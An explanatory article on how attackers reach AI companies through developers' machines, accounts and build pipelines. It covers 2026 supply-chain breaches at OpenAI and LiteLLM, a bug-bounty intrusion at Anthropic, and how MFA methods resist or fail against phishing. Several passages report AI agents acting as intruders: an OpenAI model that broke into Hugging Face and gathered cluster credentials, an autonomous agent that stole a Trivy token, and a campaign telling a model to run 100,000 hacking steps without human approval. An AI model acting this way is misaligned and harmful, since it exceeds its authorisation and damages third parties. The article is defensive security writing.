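# Securing the Computers, Accounts and Tools of AI Developers

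## What can an attacker reach through an AI developer's computer and accounts?

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, billions of numbers adjusted during training to make the model perform well. The weights are stored on servers in data centres, along with the software and data used to produce them. Developers reach those servers over the internet from ordinary laptops, using several online accounts. Securing AI developers means keeping everyone else out of those laptops and accounts. The usual controls are logins that require more than one kind of proof of identity, careful handling of keys, computers set up to resist intruders, limits on AI programs that write code, and restrictions on who can read the weights.

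Computer systems separate authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorisation, which determines what that person may do, for example read a folder or start a job. A credential is anything that proves identity, such as a password, key, token or certificate. A server identifies people only by their credentials, so an attacker who presents a developer's credential can do everything that developer is authorised to do.

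### One researcher's working day

When a researcher at an AI company unlocks her laptop, she can open the files stored on it, including source code, notes, key files and saved logins. Any program running under her user account can read most of these files too, even one she didn't mean to install.

She then signs in through single sign-on, which lets one company login open many services. A service called the identity provider checks her password and a second proof, such as a code or a small hardware key. Some kinds of second proof resist trickery far better than others. The identity provider then confirms her identity to the company's email, chat, documents, code host and cloud provider. Each of these starts a session, which keeps her logged in, and stores a small piece of data called a cookie in her browser so that she need not log in again at every click. Someone who copies that cookie can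 often continue the session from another machine without the password or the second proof.

To fetch the latest code, a developer runs a command that contacts the company's repositories, where engineers store software and its history. The command authenticates with a key file or an access token saved on her laptop, not with her browser session. Many access tokens are bearer tokens, strings that give access to whoever holds them. Her token may open every repository she can read, including the training code.

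Her experiment needs some packages, or software written by other people. She downloads them from a public package registry, which requires no credentials. The packages run on her laptop with her permissions, so a malicious one can read the cookies, keys and tokens stored there. In *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* (2022), Ladish and Heim gave the similar example of a browser plug-in that quietly steals a developer's source code.

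Around midday the developer starts a training job on a cluster, a large group of linked processors that the company owns or rents. A cloud credential, perhaps valid for a few hours, authorises her to launch it. The job then runs under its own identity, which has permission to read the training data and write results to storage. Those results include checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals. In the afternoon she reads a checkpoint to test the model's progress. If her account can read that storage folder, an attacker who takes control of the account through her laptop can read the weights too.

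How easily an attacker can copy a model's weights depends on the company. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, noted that the weights of the most advanced models run to terabytes, which makes copying them easier to spot, and that most work with a model does not require unrestricted access to the full weights. A company can let researchers send questions to a model without letting them download it, but many researchers can download it because that is convenient.

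A developer can publish a software package for outside users by uploading it with a publishing token, or by approving a change and leaving the rest to the build pipeline, the automated system that tests, packages and publishes code. The pipeline holds its own credentials, and a person who can change what it builds can use them without seeing them. Publishing can also go wrong without an attacker. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally exposed 500,000 lines of the source code of Claude Code, its coding agent, through a packaging error, according to the OECD's incident entry *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026).

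### Why a developer's account matters more than an ordinary employee's

A recruiter's or accountant's login opens mail, documents and personal data, and its theft can hurt a company badly. A developer's login usually opens those too, plus systems that hold code other people's computers will run. Developers' machines also accumulate credentials, because each tool on them needs its own access. Sophos' *GitHub internal repositories breached* describes how, in May 2026, attackers got a poisoned code-editor extension onto one GitHub employee's device and used the tokens it collected to copy about 3,800 of the company's private repositories. In a statement carried by PC Gamer's *Devs, be careful what you plug in*, GitHub called that figure "directionally consistent" with its investigation and said the attackers had taken only internal repositories.

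An attacker can get into a company's systems through an employee's personal computer. In 2022 an intruder recorded what a senior engineer at LastPass, a maker of password managers, typed on the engineer's personal computer. This gave the intruder access to an internal vault of keys, and through it to backups of customers' data.

System administrators and help-desk staff who can reset passwords may hold even more power than researchers. AI companies are unusual in how many people outside those two roles need access to the main asset, the model weights. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who directed the RAND work on weights, gives the example of a company that grants 50 employees full read access and is 98% sure of each one. The chance that all 50 stay honest is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the chance of a leak is nearly two-thirds.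 Nevo was discussing bribery and extortion, but the same calculation applies to the chance that an attacker takes over at least one account. It assumes that the 50 risks are independent. If colleagues install the same malicious package, they share a risk, which for the same individual odds makes at least one failure somewhat less likely and several at once more likely.

### Copying model weights

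The first of an attacker's four possible aims is to steal the weights, which are the product of everything the company spent to develop the model. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, whereas someone who already has the weights can generate a thousand tokens (roughly 750 words) for less than half a cent. A thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, but can perhaps infer it from the weights.

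The safety argument is that a company can watch for misuse and close accounts when it runs its own model, but not when a thief runs a copy on other machines. Some protections are copied with the model, since developers train it to refuse certain requests, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, places many safeguards in the weights themselves. But anyone who has the weights can change them. Nevo pointed out that a thief can remove the refusals by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the New York University security professor Justin Cappos called such safeguards "effectively meaningless" in models whose developers publish the weights.

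Cancelling a stolen credential prevents further downloads, but the attacker keeps anything already downloaded. Anlatan, the company behind the AI service NovelAI, faced this problem when its model leaked. In a takedown notice to GitHub, Anlatan (2022) complained that a user was distributing its model and development code for the second time, and listed more than 20 further copies of the repository.

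The safety argument for preventing model theft is strongest for models well ahead of anything public, especially those a company has held back because of what they can do. Capable models are already free to download, and if a stolen model can do little that a free one cannot, its theft adds little danger, however much the owner loses. The Chinese company Moonshot says its open-weight Kimi K3 trails the best closed models overall but beats some of them at certain tasks. The fact that a better model usually follows within months is a weaker reason to discount the danger. Nevo argued that this matters if the worry is economic competition, though even then a thief might gain years, but matters very little if the worry is that someone will use the stolen model to do something terrible.

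### Taking algorithmic insights

An attacker may prefer to learn how to build such models. Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design know-how behind a model, such as a cheaper training method or a better way of cleaning data, and they are spread across code, documents and people. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), measures their value in computing power. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months.

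In May 2026, hackers stole source code and internal repositories from the French company Mistral AI and threatened to leak them. Mistral confirmed a breach that began with a contaminated software kit and said its core systems and user data were unaffected, according to the OECD's entry *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026), a machine-written summary of press reports. It is unknown whether the stolen code contained anything a rival could not have worked out alone.

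Insights are harder to guard than weights. The weights are one enormous file that a company can keep in a few places. An insight, even one of the most valuable, may be only a few sentences long, and it exists at once in the code, in a design document, in a chat thread and in the heads of everyone who works with it. Engineers need it to do their jobs, so a company cannot simply lock it away. Outsiders can sometimes guess it from the way a product behaves. Experts at a RAND workshop said that even the transformer's attention mechanism, an idea at the base of modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

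When an attacker wants to steal research insights, the difference in value between a developer's account and an ordinary employee's is smaller, because a manager's slides or a recruiter's chat history can also contain them. Login controls also can't stop employees from revealing insights in casual conversation.

Anyone with enough hardware can use stolen weights immediately. A stolen insight is useless without the data, engineers and computing power to apply it, but a well-equipped rival can use it in every later model it trains. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggested that some insights are therefore worth more than any single model. They took no position on which insights companies should keep secret, since spreading a technique that improves medical reasoning is different from spreading one that helps build weapons.

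### Tampering with code, data or a model

An intruder with write access to a repository, dataset or build pipeline can alter a model's training data or add code that other developers will run. That code can steal their credentials, so one developer's stolen credential can lead to many others. Attackers planted malware in Microsoft's GitHub repositories to steal the credentials of people who opened the code in AI coding tools such as Claude Code. Microsoft shut down more than 70 of its repositories in response, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users*.

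Tampering with a model is harder to notice than tampering with code, because nobody can read the weights line by line, so companies have to check for it after a break-in. After an intrusion in July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for much of the field, reported no evidence of changes to its public models and verified that its published packages were clean (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The intruder, an AI agent, had collected cloud and cluster credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. OpenAI later said that one of its own models was responsible (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026).

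### Using or reselling computing power and AI access

An attacker pursuing the fourth aim can profit even if the developer has no valuable secrets, because training clusters and paid access to AI models are both expensive. The attacker can use either at the owner's expense or sell the access to others. An API key, the string that identifies a paying customer's software to an AI service, is enough to use the paid models.

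In 2026, the security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI server. One visitor sent it instructions for a whole hacking campaign, telling the model to look for targets, steal databases and credentials, and install cryptocurrency miners, for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (2026) reported that the decoy logged more than 127,000 outside requests, most of them scans, attempts to use stolen API keys or searches for exposed configuration files. The decoy recorded attempts, so it cannot show how many succeed elsewhere.

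Unauthorized access to a model can create safety risks as well as charges. According to Gizmodo's *Some Unknown Group Is Reportedly Using Claude Mythos Without Permission*, Anthropic said it was investigating a report that an unknown group was using its Claude Mythos model through a supplier's systems. Anthropic had already judged the model too dangerous for general release. A group with this kind of access does not have the model's weights, and Anthropic can still cut it off.

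Distillation, training one model on another's answers, is a separate problem. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese laboratories had exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that "theft" is an inaccurate word for this. The laboratories did not copy files or take over developers' accounts, so controls on developers' laptops would not have stopped them.

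### Has anyone stolen the weights of a leading model?

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. A year later, this still appears to be true of the leading companies. Attackers who broke into Mistral, GitHub and Hugging Face in 2026 took source code, datasets or credentials, but none of the companies has reported losing the weights of a private model. That autumn, the Reuters reporter Alexandra Alper wrote in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that few cases of weight theft were known, without naming any. She was reporting on letters in which the US congressman Ro Khanna asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt.

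How many models have been stolen depends on what counts as theft. RAND counted one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked and could not be pulled back. In early 2023, Meta began giving the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and a copy appeared online within two weeks. That leak required no break-in at Meta, because outsiders already had copies. Mistral's chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. Anlatan's case looks more like theft, but the notice doesn't make clear how the files first got out, and NovelAI was a small company's product.

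The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that no government has secretly copied a model. People from national security interviewed by RAND said that the vast majority of top-tier state operations they knew of had never become public, and the most capable intruders typically go undiscovered for years. In the SolarWinds operation, which began in 2019 and is attributed by investigators to Russian intelligence, hackers spent about 14 months inside the networks of companies and US government departments before anyone caught them.

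## How have attackers got into AI companies through developers?

Few break-ins at AI companies have become public, and most of those date from 2026. The New York Times reported an earlier one in July 2024. In early 2023, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging and copied details from a forum where employees discussed the company's newest technology. The intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff and the board in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, because they believed the intruder was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. The public has never learned how the intruder got in or which control failed.

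Companies have published more about the 2026 intrusions, partly because these were hard to keep secret. A company that has shipped malicious software has to warn everyone who installed it, and a company that replaces the certificates on its apps has to ask users to update.

### OpenAI, May 2026

On 11 May 2026, researchers at Aikido Security discovered a coordinated attack on public package registries. LiteLLM (2026), a software maker, counted malicious versions of more than 170 packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript, and of two packages on PyPI, the registry for Python. One of the two was a fake release of Mistral AI's Python package. The attackers also tampered with packages from TanStack, whose libraries many web applications use.

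OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that malware from TanStack packages infected the devices of two OpenAI employees. The attackers then got into a small number of internal source code repositories that those employees could open, and searched them for credentials. OpenAI confirmed that the attackers copied "limited credential material" from the repositories and said that they took no other code or information. It found no evidence that they had reached customer data or production systems, or altered its software.

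Some of those repositories held the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps. Before running an app, an operating system can check the signature to confirm who made it, so anyone with OpenAI's certificate and its key could try to pass off malware as ChatGPT. OpenAI did not report that the attackers had copied the certificates, and it found no malicious software with its signature. It replaced the certificates as a precaution, since the owner of a secret usually can't rule out that an intruder who could read it made a copy.

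Replacing the certificates was slow because cancelling the old one would have made macOS block new downloads and first launches of every OpenAI app signed with it. OpenAI gave Mac users until 12 June to update, and in the meantime worked with the platform providers to stop any new notarisation under the old certificate. Notarisation is Apple's check of an app before its maker distributes it, and macOS blocks an app without it unless the user overrides the warning.

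After an earlier attack through Axios, a JavaScript library, OpenAI had begun configuring its package managers to refuse new software versions until a set time after their release, a rule called a package cool-down. The company was introducing the setting in phases, and the two employees' devices had not yet received it. According to OpenAI, the updated configuration would have prevented them from downloading the malware.

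That is the company's own judgement of what would have happened, but it is easy to believe because the malicious version was new and a cool-down blocks new versions whatever they contain. OpenAI did not say how many devices already had the setting. The cool-down may have prevented many more infections if most devices had it, but if few did, the company was lucky that only two people installed the package.

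### LiteLLM, March 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway, a program through which developers can send requests to many companies' AI models. An installation often holds keys to several paid AI services. Developers and their automated systems download it about 3.4 million times a day. The company that makes it is generally called LiteLLM too.

The attack on LiteLLM began at another company, Aqua Security, which makes Trivy, an open-source scanner that developers run in their build pipelines to look for known security flaws. A scanner has to read nearly everything around it, and Trend Micro noted that this includes environment variables, where many pipelines keep passwords and tokens. In late February 2026, someone exploited a misconfigured workflow in Trivy's GitHub automation and stole a powerful access token. Trend Micro identified the thief by the handle MegaGame10418, while SOCRadar's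 *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) attributes the theft to an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw.

Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March and began replacing its credentials, but did not replace them all at once. It later concluded that the attackers may have seen some of the new tokens. On 19 March at 17:43 UTC, a criminal group known as TeamPCP used the remaining access to change 76 of the 77 version labels on one of Trivy's GitHub components so that they pointed to malicious code. Developers whose pipelines fetched the component by one of those labels now received the attackers' version. Four minutes later, the group published a malicious release of the scanner itself.

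LiteLLM's pipeline automatically installed Trivy, a scanner that attackers had compromised. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, named three weaknesses that let the attackers use the scanner to hijack LiteLLM. The pipeline did not pin Trivy to an exact version. All the pipeline's steps shared one environment, so the scanner could read secrets meant for the publishing step. Those secrets were long-lived tokens for PyPI and other registries, which the attackers could steal and use later. Pinning an older version of Trivy would have kept the malware out, and short-lived publishing credentials would have given the attackers much less time to use what they stole.

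On 24 March the attackers used what they had stolen to publish LiteLLM 1.82.7 on PyPI at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) said they appeared to have uploaded both straight to PyPI, bypassing the company's normal release process. The malicious code therefore never appeared in LiteLLM's public repository, where a reviewer might have noticed it. It collected cloud credentials, database passwords and the keys that developers use to log in to servers, then sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

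In version 1.82.7, the malicious code ran only when a program loaded the affected part of LiteLLM. The attackers added a startup file to 1.82.8, so the code ran whenever Python started on the machine, even if the developer never used LiteLLM. Many people had LiteLLM without choosing it, because popular tools for building AI agents install it as a component. Customers who used LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made bundle of the program and everything it needs, were safe because the company fixes which package versions go into it.

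PyPI quarantined both releases after about 40 minutes. A bug in the attackers' code made it start processes without limit until machines ran out of memory, and engineers who investigated the crashes traced them to LiteLLM. SOCRadar judged that the theft would have gone on for considerably longer without the bug.

The scale of the theft became clearer in August, when researchers obtained the stolen data. Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026) reported that the security firm Hudson Rock had analysed an archive of 433,909 files. Hudson Rock traced 118,829 of them to 2,488 corporate domains. Each of those files recorded what the malware found on one run of a build pipeline. CloudSEK, another security firm, counted close to 2,500 organisations in a separate dataset. Alon Gal, Hudson Rock's chief technology officer, attributed all the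 stolen data to the 40 minutes in which the malicious versions of LiteLLM were available.

That explanation was wrong for most of the victims. SOCRadar examined records covering 2,188 organisations, with a timestamp for when the malware first collected data from each. For 2,085 of them, or 95%, that was before 24 March, before any malicious version of LiteLLM existed. The earliest record dates from 18:05 UTC on 19 March, eighteen minutes after the attackers published the malicious Trivy, so the thefts began with the scanner and lasted about five days. SecurityWeek (2026) also concluded that Trivy, not LiteLLM, was behind the exposure.

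At most 103 organisations in those records therefore first lost data on the day of the LiteLLM releases. Some of the others may also have installed LiteLLM, and the records come from build pipelines, so they may miss developers who installed it on their own computers. Even so, the figure of 2,500 organisations mainly reflects the Trivy attack. GitGuardian's *Inside the LiteLLM Hack* (2026) connects those organisations to the 40-minute window, as do many accounts from the week the archive came to light.

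The August figures count exposure, and it is unknown how many organisations suffered further harm. SOCRadar rated 56% of its matches as high confidence. Its records show OpenAI API keys from 157 organisations and Amazon cloud keys from 321. An exposed key does no damage if its owner replaces it in time, but some owners were slow. When the security researcher Kevin Beaumont contacted a large US technology company, it told him it had already replaced its stolen credentials. He tried them, as the company's disclosure policy allowed, and almost all still worked.

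The EU's cybersecurity service, CERT-EU, concluded with high confidence that attackers had used the Trivy stage of the campaign to get into a European Commission cloud account, from which they took about 92 gigabytes of compressed data. Mercor, an AI recruiting firm, said the LiteLLM attack had affected it, and the extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken four terabytes of its data.

### LiteLLM, October 2026

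According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, after the March attack LiteLLM moved its releases to a private repository, began signing its Docker images, and allowed only one account, tied to a particular laptop in its office, to publish. Seven months later, another attacker published a malicious version through this process. GitGuardian found no source that connects the two incidents.

The mistake behind the October attack dates from 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM published a configuration file to a public GitHub repository. The file contained the master key to an internal service that the company used to run AI agents. The team removed the file about three hours later and listed the exposed keys for revocation. But "key revocation did not occur for the master key", LiteLLM's Oliver Jensen and Mateo Wang wrote, as quoted in The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub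 Tokens* (2026). Anyone who had copied the key in those three hours could go on using it, and the company had no further reason to check.

On 10 October, four and a half months later, the attacker used the key to log in to the agent service and found a GitHub token there. LiteLLM had stored the token so that its agents could propose changes to code. That task needs few permissions, but the token belonged to an owner of the company's GitHub organisation and wasn't restricted to particular repositories, so the attacker could now do nearly anything to any of them.

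The attacker used it that same evening to get more tokens. Between 22:11 and 22:12 UTC, the attacker added code to temporary branches of two repositories. The code made LiteLLM's automation send out the GitHub tokens of two engineers who had maintainer rights to the software. Minutes later the attacker deleted the records of those runs, then published nothing for the next eleven days. The events of 21 October took a little over four hours.

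| Time on 21 October (UTC) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 10:08 to 11:08 | The attacker overrides the rules that protect important code from unreviewed changes, and points the release pipeline to a lookalike repository, "Berri-AI/litellm" instead of "BerriAI/litellm" |
| 11:39 | The pipeline publishes the malicious version 1.107.0 on PyPI |
| 11:46 | The pipeline publishes malicious Docker images |
| 11:53 to 11:54 | The attacker deletes the records of the release |
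| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security firm Upwind, reports the attack |
| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the release |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing the malicious Docker images or replacing them with clean ones |

Under LiteLLM's normal rule, an authorised engineer starts a release and the account on the office laptop approves it. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed the rule to send customers bug fixes more often, so any two engineers could start and approve a release between them. The attacker started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with another's, and GitHub had no way to detect that one person was using both.

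The older rule would probably have made the attack harder, because the attacker is not known to have controlled the office laptop. But it might not have stopped the attack. The attacker had already used an owner's token to override one set of protections and could perhaps have changed the approval rule too, though someone might have noticed the extra steps. The attacker had held the owner's access since 10 October and struck in the week that the rule changed, possibly by coincidence.

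LiteLLM's own pipeline signed the malicious release, so a customer who checked the signature would have found it valid. This kind of signature confirms which system produced a file but gives no assurance about the code in it, which here came from the attacker's repository.

The malware again stole credentials and ran whenever Python started. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reported that it also searched for the login files of AI coding tools, including Codex, Claude, Gemini and Cursor. The security firm Wiz put the number of downloads at about 49,000, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM*. Automated systems account for many downloads of any popular package, so that is not a count of victims. Within about four and a half hours, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which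 AI models they could be used to run.

LiteLLM at first believed that the tokens had come from its logs, because Claude Code sometimes included a user's GitHub token in text that the gateway recorded. It gave this explanation on the day of the attack, and several news reports repeated it. LiteLLM published the account of the master key on 23 October, two days after the attack, once it had finished reconstructing what the attacker did. It added that some of its earlier statements had been inaccurate or incomplete.

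### Anthropic, October 2026

Cathedral is a start-up that does offensive and defensive hacking for the US government. Its founders are former members of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office. In early October 2026 it told Anthropic that it had got into the company's internal systems under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find and report security flaws.

Cathedral's researchers spent a few days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. They then gave the task to AI agents, which found a way in within 12 hours through flaws in business software that Anthropic buys from other companies. Many other firms use this software for sales and administrative work, according to Inc. Russia's summary of a Washington Post report. Cathedral told the software's makers about the flaws but did not name the products, for security reasons.

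The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems, including contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It said Cathedral did not reach source code, model weights, customers' messages or the models' answers. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* quotes Anthropic as saying that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. Anthropic also shut down the affected services until their makers confirmed they had fixed the flaws.

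The two companies agree on the main facts but disagree about how serious the intrusion was and whether Cathedral behaved properly. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the consequences for national security, and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice. Each has something to gain from its version, since Cathedral sells security services and had recently won contracts from three federal agencies, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

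How serious the incident was depends largely on what the Slack messages contained. Inc. Russia reported that some of them discussed the company's advanced models. If researchers used those channels to work out training methods, a hostile intruder could have learned valuable algorithmic insights without access to a code repository. If the messages contained only scheduling and general talk, the loss would have been closer to an ordinary leak of office chat. Neither company has published enough to settle this. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's findings and called them serious. He thought Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better.

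Neither company's description of this intrusion mentions a developer's account or computer, so better protection of developers' laptops would not have prevented it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did not need an employee's login to get in either, since they began with a malicious dataset that ran code on one of its servers.

### How far do these cases generalise?

These few incidents cannot show how often attackers use each route, and two of them happened at the same company. All of them are known because a company or a reporter published them, and attacks that are easy to notice are more likely to be published. People noticed the March attack on LiteLLM because computers crashed, and an outside researcher reported the October attack 27 minutes after the malicious version appeared.

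These incidents also include no confirmed case of phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into entering a password or code on a fake site. This is only weak evidence that phishing is rare, because companies seldom announce failed attempts, and attackers have good reason to look for another way into companies with strong logins. A small laboratory that still relies on passwords may face a different mix of attacks than OpenAI or Anthropic does.

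The cases are more useful for showing how an attack can get past a particular control, because that depends on how the technology works, not on the number of cases. Phishing-resistant MFA, the strongest common form of login, uses a proof that works only on the genuine site. It protects the login itself, but in the three 2026 cases that involved developers' tools, the attackers either ran code on a machine that already held credentials or presented a key or token that needed no login. The table gives a judgement for each case, based on what the companies disclosed.

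| Case | Way in | Credential abused | Would phishing-resistant MFA have stopped it? | What limited the damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI forum, 2023 | Not public | Not public | Impossible to judge | The forum was separate from the systems that held the models |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Poisoned TanStack packages on two employees' devices | The employees' access to code repositories, and credentials stored there | No, the malware ran on devices already in use | The two employees could open only some repositories; OpenAI isolated the devices and replaced credentials |
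| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Poisoned Trivy scanner in the build pipeline | Long-lived publishing tokens | No, the tokens worked without a person logging in | PyPI quarantined the releases in about 40 minutes; official Docker images used pinned versions |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Master key left valid after publication | Master key, an owner's GitHub token and two engineers' tokens | Not at login; a fresh physical check for each approval might have | An outside researcher raised the alarm quickly; enterprise customers used a separate private registry |
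| Anthropic, October 2026 | Flaws in other companies' business software | Not public | Probably not, if the flaws bypassed login | Code and weights stayed out of reach; monitoring caught some activity; the intruders were testers |

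## How do second factors work, and which of them can be phished?

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) is meant to stop attackers who have only a stolen password, though attackers who poison a developer's tools can often bypass the login page, as several did in 2026. MFA asks for two different kinds of proof from three options: something the user knows, such as a password; something the user has, such as a phone or hardware key; or something the user is, such as a fingerprint. The second proof is nearly always something the user has. The user has to send the website evidence of having it, and a fake website can intercept some kinds of evidence but not others.

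SP 800-63B-4, a guideline for federal agencies from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts login methods by whether they resist phishing (Choong, Regenscheid and colleagues, 2025). A method counts as phishing-resistant only if it keeps the user's proof from an impostor's site "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant", so a method that is safe only when users read web addresses carefully does not qualify.

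### Text-message codes

When a user logs in with a text-message code, the site generates a random number, usually six digits long, and texts it to the phone number on file. The user types it into the login page, and the site checks that it matches. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* allows a site to accept each code only once and for no more than ten minutes.

Someone can enter the right code without having the phone, because they only need to read messages sent to its number. The phone company controls the number and can move it to a new SIM card, as it does for customers who lose their phones. In SIM swapping, an attacker persuades or bribes the company's staff to move the victim's number to a card in the attacker's phone, which then receives the victim's codes. The victim may notice only that her phone has lost its signal.

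NIST advises sites to look for a recent SIM change or number transfer before sending a code. It also classes codes sent over the phone network as "restricted", the only method with that status. An organisation that uses them must offer an alternative, warn users about the risk and plan for when NIST stops accepting them.

### App codes

An authenticator app produces codes without receiving any message. When the user sets it up, usually by scanning a square barcode, the site and the app store the same secret key. Afterwards each can calculate the current code separately, because both have the key and a clock. M'Raihi, Machani and colleagues (2011), in *TOTP*, set out the standard formula:

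code = Truncate(HMAC(K, T)), where T = Unix time / 30, rounded down

K is the secret key. Unix time is the number of seconds since the start of 1970, and T goes up by one every 30 seconds, so it changes from 1 to 2 at second 60. HMAC is a keyed hash that mixes K and T into 160 bits, from which nobody can practically work back to K. Truncate uses the last four bits to choose which 31 bits to read as a number, then keeps that number's last six digits.

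A six-digit code has a million possible values. Sites usually also accept slightly old codes, in case the phone's clock is wrong or the user types slowly. If a site accepts the current code and the two before it, three codes in a million are correct at any moment. The chance that at least one of ten guesses succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.000003)^10, or about 0.003% (one in 33,000).

Those odds depend on how many guesses the site allows. With no limit, an attacker who already knew the password and sent ten guesses a second would have an even chance of getting in after a little over six hours. NIST lets a site allow up to 100 failures in a row before it disables the method, which would give the attacker about a one in 3,300 chance. It also advises sites to reset the count when the real user logs in, so an attacker who made 99 guesses between a user's daily logins would have about a 10% chance of getting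 in within a year if nobody noticed the roughly 36,000 failed attempts.

App codes are immune to SIM swapping, because the secret is stored in the app and isn't tied to the phone number. But the site has to keep a copy of every user's secret, and anyone who steals those copies can generate the users' codes. M'Raihi and colleagues recommended that sites encrypt the secrets and decrypt each one only to check a code.

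### Push prompts and number matching

With a push prompt, the user taps a button instead of typing a code. After she enters her password, the site sends a notification to an app on her phone, where she can approve the login. In the simplest version, the prompt looks the same whether she or someone else started the login. An attacker who has her password can start one login after another until she taps "approve" by mistake or to stop the notifications. NIST calls these "authentication fatigue" attacks and advises sites to limit the number of prompts they send.

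With number matching, the login page displays a number that the user has to type into the app. A user who did not start the login doesn't have the number, so she cannot approve it by reflex. But an attacker who started the login can see the number, and may phone her, pose as IT support and read it out.

NIST now requires the user to copy something from one device to the other. It no longer accepts prompts that show a number on both screens and ask the user to confirm that the numbers match, because people approve without comparing. It also does not accept prompts that offer a short list of numbers to choose from. If the list has three numbers, a user who taps one at random approves the attacker's login one time in three.

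### Security keys and passkeys

A passkey has two mathematically linked parts, a private key and a public key. The private key can sign data, which means producing a number, called a signature, that nobody could produce for that data without the key. Anyone with the public key can check the signature but cannot create one. The site stores only the public key, so a thief who copies its database cannot use it to log in. The user's phone or computer can hold the private key, and so can a security key, a small device that connects by USB or wirelessly.

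Browsers and sites follow a standard called WebAuthn, from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). According to W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), the user first registers a passkey with a site. When a developer registers one with the site that hosts her code, for example, the site sends her browser its name and a challenge, which is a long random number (32 bytes in W3C's sample code). Her device asks for a touch, a fingerprint or a PIN, creates a new key pair for that site alone, and sends back the public key, which the site stores with her account.

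A later login goes as follows:

1. The site sends the browser a new challenge.
2. The browser checks that the page asking for the login belongs to the site whose passkey it is requesting.
3. The browser writes a short record of the type of request, the challenge and the web address of the page.
4. The device finds the passkey for that site and asks the user for a touch, fingerprint or PIN.
5. The device signs a message that covers the browser's record and some data of its own, such as whether it checked the user's fingerprint or PIN.
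6. The site looks up the stored public key and checks the signature. It also checks that the record contains the challenge it sent and its own address. If everything matches, it starts a session.

*What is clientDataJSON?* (Delitz, 2023) shows a sample of the browser's record, which is four short fields of text. When a user registers a passkey, Microsoft's server code in *DefaultPasskeyHandler.cs* checks the type, the challenge and then the address.

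A passkey can count as two factors on its own, because the user needs both the device and the PIN or fingerprint that unlocks the key. The device does not send the PIN to the site. According to NIST's *Syncable Authenticators*, a site should check whether the signed reply shows that the device verified the user, and treat the login as a single factor if it did not. Someone who steals a security key has to guess its PIN, and NIST allows at most ten wrong guesses in a row before the device locks. Ten guesses have a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding a random six-digit PIN.

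### A relay attack against an app code and a passkey

In a relay attack, also known as adversary-in-the-middle phishing, the attacker runs a fake site that passes everything between the victim and the real site. Suppose a developer who uses codes from an authenticator app follows a link to a copy of her code host's login page at a lookalike address. She types her password, and the fake site sends it to the real one. The real site accepts it and asks for a code, and the fake site shows her the same request.

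She opens her app and types the correct code. The fake site forwards it within a second or two, while it is still valid, and the real site starts a session. The real site sends the session cookie to the fake site, because the login came from there. The attacker can now use her account until the session ends. Limiting each code to one use doesn't help, because the attacker is the first to use it on the real site. NIST attributes the weakness to manual entry, because nothing ties the code to the browser session in which the user typed it.

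Now suppose she has a passkey. The fake site gets a challenge from the real site and passes it to her browser, but the attack fails when the fake page asks the browser for a signature. If the page asks for the code host's passkey, the browser returns an error because the page's address doesn't match the code host's. If it asks for a passkey for its own address, her device has none, because she never registered there.

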